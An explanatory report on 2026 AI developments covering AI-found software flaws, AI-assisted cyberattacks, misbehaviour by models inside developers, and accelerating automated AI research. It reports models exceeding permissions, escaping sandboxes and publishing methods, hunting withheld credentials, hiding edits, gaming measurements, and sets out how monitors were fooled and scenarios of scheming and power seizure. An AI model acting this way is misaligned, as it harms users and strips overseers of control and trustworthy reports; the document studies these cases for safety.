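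The partners found flaws quickly, and by 22 May they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic separately searched over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the high or critical rating.

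Repair was much slower. For open-source software, figures from Anthropic's public dashboard can be compared at two dates. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the 22 May figures to a security mailing list, and the current page from Anthropic (2026) gives the 2 November figures. Both sets cover flaws of every severity, and the November figures include flaws that other Claude models found.

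| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled in those 164 days, but the backlog still tripled. Anthropic reported an average of about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched just over three, and users aren't protected until they install the patches. These figures are rough because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and 3,225 of the November reports went out without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the company has removed many duplicates from the later count.

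Finding a flaw now takes a model and some money, but someone still has to confirm it, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. Severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code can move faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. Firms using a security tool that runs on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks.

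In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches, called the data "fishy" and objected to a company that withholds details and asks for trust. Details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic had a reason to withhold them. Its dashboard now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can check later that nobody has altered it. But the dashboard covers only open-source software, not what the partners found in their own, so outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the figure of more than ten thousand flaws.

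### How soon others caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April, less than a month after Mythos Preview, and scored about as well on AISI's expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the scores as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Epoch AI still rates the April version of Mythos Preview much better at exploitation. Some people who called the two models equal had seen results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

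By the summer, four closed models (ones whose developers keep the weights) that had finished The Last Ones range were on public sale. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on it than Claude Mythos 5, the successor Anthropic launched in June. But the testers ran the American closed models with their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers could not use all of this capability.

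Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so the date of the first comparable open-weight model is especially important for misuse. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI called the gap preparation time for defenders. Counted from April, that gap would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November, although AISI warned that open models might not repeat so large a jump on schedule.

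Open-weight models have roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, but the exact date depends on the test. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer announced a late-July release of its weights, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, found it far behind at exploitation. It never achieved full control in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert judges that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from around September, reached the level of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on AISI's new ranges.

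Defenders therefore had a head start of about five to seven months over people with an unrestricted copy. By the end of that period, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

The newer models are cheap as well. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models got less far. The price of hacking with AI fell within months, for criminals as well as everyone else, whereas in Kokotajlo's scenarios a dangerous system could be too expensive for most of the economy.

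### Trespassers, attackers and the case for openness

The limits on access failed on the first day, 7 April, when a small group of outsiders who collect information about unreleased models got into Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also guessed where to find the model. Fortune (2026) adds that the group had used the model ever since but had not attacked anyone with it. The public was lucky, because that choice was entirely the group's. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence at the time that the intrusion had affected its own systems.

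Real attacks with AI began before Mythos Preview existed. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, dates the first large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI to autumn 2025. In its next case, from July 2026, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network, which looks more like loss of control than misuse. In August, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country.

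October was worse, with security specialists disclosing so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". Attackers with suspected links to China used one of the flaws, PHP2Shell, to break into a network affiliated with the US government, with help from AI. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports 25 compromised servers, and *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) counts 24 firewalls. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a similar break-in at a European government body, where intruders reached password data and left signs that AI agents had done some of the work. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026)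 reports that ransomware gangs used AI agents against an estimated 62 organisations, with people approving the agents' actions.

These attacks show that criminals and governments adopted AI agents for hacking within months of getting them. The evidence does not link the October attacks to Mythos Preview, or show that the attackers needed a model as good. The 2025 campaign succeeded with weaker AI, and skilled state hackers broke into government networks long before any of these models existed.

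Lambert made the strongest case that Anthropic's caution was unnecessary. In early autumn he argued that if the company had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in risk. His evidence was GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month with little visible harm. After Black October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He also noted that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to write one that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still have to lure the victim to the right website.

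A quiet month is weak evidence, because careful intruders may stay hidden for longer than that. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had been finding and patching flaws for five months, so its first month can't show what would have happened in April, when the oldest flaws were still open and only Anthropic's partners knew about any of them. But thousands of reported flaws were still unpatched in the autumn, so the head start can't fully explain the calm. Lambert is probably right that an early leak would not have been a disaster, but it would have given criminals the model at the same time as the people trying to repair the software.

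Until June, only Anthropic's staff and contractors, employees of the partner organisations and a few people with unauthorised access could misuse Mythos Preview. Any of them could have done serious damage while the model had no measurable effect on the economy. A ransomware gang with no inside contact had to wait for a rival company's product and get past its safeguards, or wait until about September for weights it could download. The same restrictions shut out defenders. A hospital that was not a partner could not search its own systems with Mythos Preview in April, and depended on others to find and fix the flaws in its software and send it the updates before the autumn.

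## Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic: unwanted actions before release

The restrictions that kept Claude Mythos Preview from ransomware gangs did not protect Anthropic from the model's own actions. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff used the model to write code, generate data and run experiments on the company's computers, often with little supervision. In the six weeks before Anthropic officially announced the model, early versions leaked material, broke rules and disrupted researchers' work. This behaviour began before the model had any customers. It did not amount to loss of control, but it was the kind of behaviour that could lead to it.

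### The 24-hour check

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model as soon as a version had passed the tests run during training. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that Anthropic feared the model might damage internal systems, so the company added a 24-hour check for the first time. During the check, only a small group of testers had access, and nobody could run the model in programming tools that let it act by itself.

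Specialists in security, alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and interpretability (what happens inside a model as it works) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. In one, an AI system simulated users and looked for bad behaviour. Another replayed a week of real requests from staff. Security specialists also tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

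The model refused to steal either, even under pressure, and the team found no coherent misaligned goals, meaning aims of its own that it pursued across tasks. There were some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped. The team recommended going ahead, and Anthropic opened the model to its staff after research leaders reviewed the findings.

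Anthropic later concluded that the check had missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only in monitored internal use. The company worried most about long sessions in which the model worked by itself, which its automated tester has trouble simulating convincingly. The short deadline led people to concentrate on blatant failures. Limiting the check to a small group of testers made it safer, but the group tried fewer kinds of work than the whole staff would have.

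Rare behaviour is hard to catch in any test. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 responses, testers have to examine about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the rate is two in a million, they have to examine about 1.5 million. These figures hold only if the behaviour occurs as often in testing as in real work and somebody recognises it. A longer check would have helped, but probably not enough to replace watching the model at work.

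### What early versions did in internal use

Anthropic observed "a few dozen" significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one of these versions to stop an evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation on the system, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. Another time, the model prepared internal technical material for an employee and posted it publicly, which the employee had not wanted. Early versions also searched for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them, and in several cases found them.

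In a few cases the model hid what it had done. It once came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. In another case it edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the edit history.

In the most widely reported incident, a simulated user in a test told an early version of the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model escaped and emailed the researcher, which shows what it was capable of. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

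Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use gives upper limits on how often some behaviours occurred. A completion is a single response from the model, and Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.

| Behaviour | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | under 1 in 10,000 completions |
| Starting other AI agents with wider permissions than the user probably intended | under 1 in 10,000 completions |
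| Clear dishonesty | under 2 in a million completions |
| Putting confidential information where outsiders could open it | under 2 in a million completions |
| Clear cover-ups | under 1 in a million Claude Code sessions |

These rates are low, but a company full of programmers uses a model heavily. At a hypothetical million completions a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 attempts a day to get around restrictions. Many of the attempts that Anthropic detected failed, and none was subtle. The monitoring also flagged two incidents in which the model deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but a later filter kept them from reaching a human reviewer.

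The model had also taken unwanted actions during training. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand records of training episodes, in each of which the model practises a task and is scored. The model tried to get around network restrictions to reach the internet in about 0.05% of all episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case Anthropic saw, it used the connection only for its task, typically to download data that let it cheat. Staff had noticed loosely similar cheating before they began using the model, but could not tell whether it would carry over into real work.

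Outside partners using the model on a small scale reported no serious incidents of this kind, so anyone waiting for user complaints would not have learned about the incidents inside Anthropic.

Anthropic responded by adding training exercises that penalised the model for exceeding its permissions or destroying things to complete a task. In a simulation designed to encourage destructive shortcuts, the final version took them only 0.3% of the time. It still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Anthropic's internal monitoring later detected rare unwanted actions by a successor, Mythos 5.1.

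### The mountain guide

In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, but said it probably also carried the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire experts for harder and more dangerous climbs. Staff likewise trusted Mythos Preview with wider permissions and less supervision than earlier models. When it did go wrong, it was skilled enough to get past obstacles that would have stopped a weaker model.

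Suppose an older model does something reckless in one task out of 10,000, and its successor in one out of 20,000. If staff give the successor four times as many tasks, it will cause twice as many accidents. If each accident also does three times as much damage, the total damage is six times as high, even though the new model is twice as careful. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic also blames a smaller part of the rise in incidents on somewhat worse behaviour by early versions.)

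Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, reject the climbing comparison because climbers choose to go up the mountain. They compare people to passengers on a plane and AI to its engine. They are right that most people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. But the same arithmetic applies to planes, since a safer engine can still lead to more deaths if airlines put it in bigger planes and fly them more often.

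The danger therefore depends on both what a model can do and how much access people give it. People across an economy may take years to trust a model with that access, but at Anthropic this took a few weeks at most because the people who built the model were also its first heavy users.

### How reassuring the evidence is

None of the incidents was catastrophic. In the sandbox test, the model escaped from a computer that was separate from the system holding its weights, and it did not show that it could reach them. It could not run independently of Anthropic without them. The company was fairly confident that the model had acted badly in pursuit of assigned tasks, not of a hidden goal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, rates the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

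That rating depends partly on audits that can fail. Anthropic has run four exercises in which it deliberately trained misaligned models to test whether its audits would expose them. The audits exposed the models in the first three. In the latest, they missed a model that inserted flaws into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, although Anthropic's monitoring of models as they work did detect it.

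Mythos Preview may also have behaved better in tests because it suspected it was being tested. Researchers found signs of this suspicion in its internal activity in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Outside testers never saw it start to sabotage AI safety research. But when they placed it partway through such sabotage, an early version continued in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

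Anthropic relies heavily on monitoring real work because this largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. But a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to fool the monitoring system, and the best method got past it nearly every time. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could find and use such methods reliably without being told about them. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that companies should rely less on tests before deployment and more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and repeatedly deciding whether to keep them running.

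Anthropic warned that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would be riskier, so safety measures have to improve faster than before to keep the risk low. By July, Anthropic was calling another model, Claude Opus 5, its most aligned on its automated behavioural tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company still raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release.

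### Incidents at other developers and outside the company

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) studied internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

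*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an earlier case of unauthorised behaviour during training, involving an AI agent called ROME. Early one morning, a firewall raised a burst of alarms about the training servers, which the team was running on Alibaba's cloud. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. When the alarms kept returning, it compared their times with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency.

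Neither action was part of the agent's tasks or helped complete them. In that respect the case is more troubling than Anthropic's, where the misbehaviour usually served the assigned task. The team still describes the actions as side effects of training an agent by reward, and doesn't attribute a long-term plan to it. In response, the team built training examples in which the agent has similar opportunities to misbehave but doesn't take them.

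OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unwanted action during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to report the result only on the company's internal chat, but the task came from a public contest in which entrants were told to post their results online. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted the result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and several record-setting entries later used it, so an unreleased model accidentally influenced other people's research.

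After this and other incidents it had not tested for, OpenAI suspended internal use. It built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The monitor looks at the whole session because a series of steps can add up to something forbidden even if each step looks acceptable. OpenAI then restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

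The incidents that did the most harm to outsiders happened in Anthropic's own pre-release tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, the earliest from January 2026, in which Claude models entered other organisations' real computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside partner. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty setting had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used what it obtained from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

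In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the internet was simulated. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite plenty of evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 session with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, but its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its new blocking monitors reliably catch such actions. Its other new monitors read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated too.

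## AI research automated inside one company

The incidents inside Anthropic were separate acts, such as a leaked document or a disrupted experiment. A model that helps build its successor could do more lasting harm, because the successor may inherit its faults and pass them on to later models.

*Automated AI research* means AI systems do most of the work of developing better AI systems. They write the training code, invent practice tasks, grade the new model's answers and choose which experiments to run. This work also shapes what the new model will try to achieve. Suppose a model has learned to pursue high scores more than what people want. It grades millions of its successor's answers and slightly favours those that look good over those that are right. The successor learns the same preference, becomes more skilled, and grades the answers of the model after it. The company's engineers may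 see only good test results, because the older model also wrote many of the tests. People outside the company see no sign of the problem, because none of these models has gone on sale.

### Agent-4 and Agent-5

The best-known account of this process is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose models are named Agent-1 to Agent-5. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a 2026 blog post, *Beware delaying public deployment*, that sums up the decisive events. Late in 2027, Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds Agent-5, whose goals differ from those the company wanted. By December Agent-5 is superintelligent, and company and government leaders defer to it. In 2030 one of its descendants kills off humanity.

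In this story, people have to act before the end of 2027, more than two years before anyone dies. At that point the public is using models months out of date, and only the company and a few senior officials know how fast the research is going. The boom in robots and factories comes afterwards, so anyone relying on growth figures would see the danger too late.

*AI 2027* is only a scenario, with far more detail than anyone could predict. It also has a second ending, in which the company slows down and regains control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 the single most likely year for these events, but their median dates were later, and they have since revised them. They later built a forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives that model's median date for superintelligence as mid-2030, two and a half years after the scenario's date. Events in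 2026 then moved expectations earlier. In November Mowshowitz judged that real progress was several months ahead of the scenario, and Kokotajlo now gives better than even odds to an intelligence explosion before 2029. With any of these dates, the decisive moment would still come long before the visible disaster.

### Loss of control and concentrated power

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, described two dangers of internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. One is that people lose control of AI through the research process. In Apollo's hypothetical example, a system assigned to improve AI research cuts the cost of training by two thirds, so the staff give it harder work and more computing power. Then it runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. Each time it quietly gets around one of these obstacles, its work goes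 better and training reinforces the habit. Eventually it is *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It could keep hidden copies of itself, tamper with the monitoring or sabotage safety research that might expose it or its successors.

The incidents inside Anthropic are evidence for only the first part of this scenario, because the company found no sign of a plan that lasted from one task to the next. But a system that schemed well would leave little evidence, so finding none is less reassuring than it would be for most other faults.

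Faster progress makes the checking harder. Apollo starts from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same performance takes a third of the computation a year later. If automated researchers raised this to nine times a year, a year of progress at the old pace would take six months, because two threefold improvements make a ninefold one. (This doubles the rate of progress, since efficiency grows exponentially, though Apollo calls it a tripling.) Safety staff would have half as long to examine each model before a better one replaced it.

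The other danger is that a company, or a few people in it, gains enormous power before anyone outside notices. Governments can watch for chip purchases and new power lines, but a company can improve its algorithms without either, so it could go through an intelligence explosion in its existing data centres. It would then have something like a large workforce of experts working around the clock on whatever its owners chose.

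Apollo adds that a small group could use such systems to seize power from an elected government. A coup normally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to cooperate and engineers to keep the computers running, and any of them can refuse or tell a journalist. AI systems that did their work would remove those chances to stop the plot. In Apollo's example, an executive and a few trusted researchers use their unrestricted access to the company's next model to produce persuasive messages, find people's psychological weaknesses and organise complicated schemes, without junior employees having to know.

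A small incident in early 2025 shows how easily a few people can make a model serve someone's interests. Someone at Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The instruction was in the system prompt, which users do not normally see, but they found it because Grok was a public product. If only a handful of executives could use a model, no outside users could find such an instruction, and a "helpful-only" version of the model would not refuse to follow it.

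How soon such a coup could happen depends on the method. Plotters who need AI systems that already run the army or the ministries have to wait until governments have adopted AI widely, but they could use AI for hacking, blackmail and persuasion before then. Soldiers would still be human at that point, though, and rival companies with models a few months behind might expose the plot or help to defeat it. The danger is greatest if one company gets far ahead and keeps its lead secret.

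### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic wrote a capability threshold into its safety policy to try to detect this feedback loop early. Under the version in force in April 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research roughly doubles the pace of progress.

Anthropic judged in April that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The company combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score, which had started to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the change in slope. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but did not disclose the details. The company's usual tests of research skill had become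 too easy for Mythos Preview, so the judgement rested mainly on daily use. In one case the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a favourable measurement by chance. In an Anthropic survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace a junior researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools.

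In May, the outside evaluator METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the small survey behind the report and thought the company had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself.

By August, it was unclear whether AI had made research at Anthropic more than twice as fast. The company's public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version, the company conceded that the true factor might well be above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it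 plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR staff then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, and interviewed about 15 employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR found the capability score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

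METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that it already has. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

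The bend may have come from a new training method instead of AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length. Nobody credited AI assistance for that, because the AI agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so perhaps the same method produced its gains later there. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. Both explanations could be partly right if the training method started the acceleration and AI assistance now sustains it.

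Models learn to predict text before they learn to answer questions, and log-perplexity measures how badly they predict it. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

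This acceleration may owe little to automated research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to train larger models, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Prediction is also only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no matching break. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

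### Limits from computing power and judgement

Even a company with unlimited AI programmers would need chips to run experiments testing their ideas. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold. It thought that doubling the pace would take about a fortyfold productivity boost, roughly ten times what staff had estimated.

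Cotra worked backwards from METR's result and got a much smaller number. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra then assumes that research labour and experiments matter about equally:

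*speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)*

Improving algorithms three times as fast with the same number of chips takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises it to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold boost from their current internal models.

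That fits Cotra's calculation well and Anthropic's April estimate badly. If a fortyfold boost doubles the pace, and smaller boosts follow the same curve, a twelvefold boost makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. Either Anthropic overestimated how much the shortage of chips holds research back, or the staff are underestimating their boost, or something besides AI is helping. But 1.6 is within METR's wider range, so the data don't yet show which is right.

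The limit could also be much stricter than Cotra's formula implies. Under that formula, the gains from adding labour shrink but never stop, and a hundredfold increase in labour would still make algorithms improve ten times as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the extreme case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time on that work, and AI cannot speed it up, even instant coding can only double their output.

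Better judgement could loosen the limit, because a researcher who picks the right experiments needs fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure this judgement. A model or a human expert receives one of eight AI research problems and decides which experiments to run, and the same AI programmer carries them out for everyone. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single chip. A model scores 2 if it reaches a given level of performance in 10 hours and an expert needs 20.

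The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 against the best attempt by a human expert on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The top models' scores doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and have doubled every three months since. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, in what they call a naive extrapolation, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

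Other results in the same study are less impressive. The quality of the models' final answers, ignoring how much computing they used, has improved steadily without accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. The human experts produced none either, so the problems may not have called for one. When the models could no longer see how the test would score their work, their efficiency roughly halved, although four problems are too few to be sure of that. Real research at a leading company is closer to this harder version because the researchers have no reliable score to work from. It also runs on thousands of chips at once.

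TasteVal also gives the models their problems, but choosing what to work on is a large part of a scientist's skill. In *TASTE*, a separate test, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

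AI research is not yet fully automated, but the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can begin before it is. AI already does enough of the work to noticeably speed up at least one company's progress, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Limits on chips or judgement could slow the approach to full automation, but planners should not count on that.

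### The case against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that withholding a model from the public for safety can backfire. In its simplified account of a takeover, a company first uses a model internally to build a better one. The company then releases the better model, which takes over if it wants to and is able to. The takeover happens after the release, but the first model has already determined the second model's goals. A safety check before release therefore comes too late. By then the second model may be able to fake good behaviour, win the political argument over its release, or escape, and the company will be under pressure from rivals to sell such a useful model.

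Delaying public deployment widens the gap between the AI a company uses internally and the AI available to the public. The public has less time to understand what is coming, independent researchers have to study weaker models, and a few people inside the company have more power relative to everyone else. The post therefore recommends against a delay unless the company also slows development and internal use.

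Faster research makes the same release delay matter more. If a company withholds its models for four months, the public is four months of progress behind. If research doubles in speed, the same delay puts the public eight months behind at the old pace, and at ten times the speed, more than three years. A delay that did little harm in 2025 could leave the public with a badly outdated understanding of AI capabilities a few years later.

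The post makes two large concessions. One is that delaying the release of the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe probably reduces misuse in the near term. The post calls the effect over one to five years unclear, because early release also lets more defenders prepare. The other is that rivals can use a public model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers, which shortens the time before dangerous AI arrives and reduces the leader's advantage. The post calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but says the benefits probably outweigh it. A company might block customers from using a model for advanced AI research, which Anthropic has begun trying to do.

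Its most radical proposal, made in a footnote, is that once models can do nearly all of AI research, companies should release each one publicly before using it for that research. This would reverse the usual order and lose a company weeks or months of its lead each time, so few would do it voluntarily. Outsiders would also struggle to verify that staff had not used the model early. According to the same footnote, a model too dangerous for anyone to use may be too dangerous to train.

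Mythos Preview gives the argument mixed support. The post suggests that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But the delay gave people months to repair software before criminals had a comparable model. Anthropic also judged that the model could not yet speed up research dramatically, so the harm from a wider gap was probably modest in April. By autumn, with progress at Anthropic perhaps twice as fast, the same delay would have done more harm.

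Public release also reveals less than the post suggests. Outside partners reported none of the serious incidents that Mythos Preview caused inside Anthropic. METR's inspectors learned more about automated research in eleven weeks at the company than its customers could have learned in a year. But they could publish only part of what they learned, and having a few inspectors does not reduce anyone's power, so inspection inside the company and public release solve different parts of the problem.

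The argument is strongest against a policy that restricts only the sale of AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) defends a plan that sounds similar. He considers mainly the interests of people now alive, many of whom would die without the medical advances that superintelligence might bring. On that basis, he often finds it best to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A pause would be badly implemented if it only kept AI systems off the market while they went on building their successors.

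## Biological weapons: what a capable model does and does not make possible

Biological weapons are a hard test for the strongest version of the claim about timelines, which is that the date of a capability alone determines when the danger arrives. A model can find software flaws or help build its successor entirely on computers, but somebody has to make a biological weapon in the physical world.

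To use a biological weapon, an attacker would need information, materials, equipment and hands-on skill to make it, and would then have to release it. An AI model can supply much of the information. It can also give advice about the rest, but a person still has to do the physical work.

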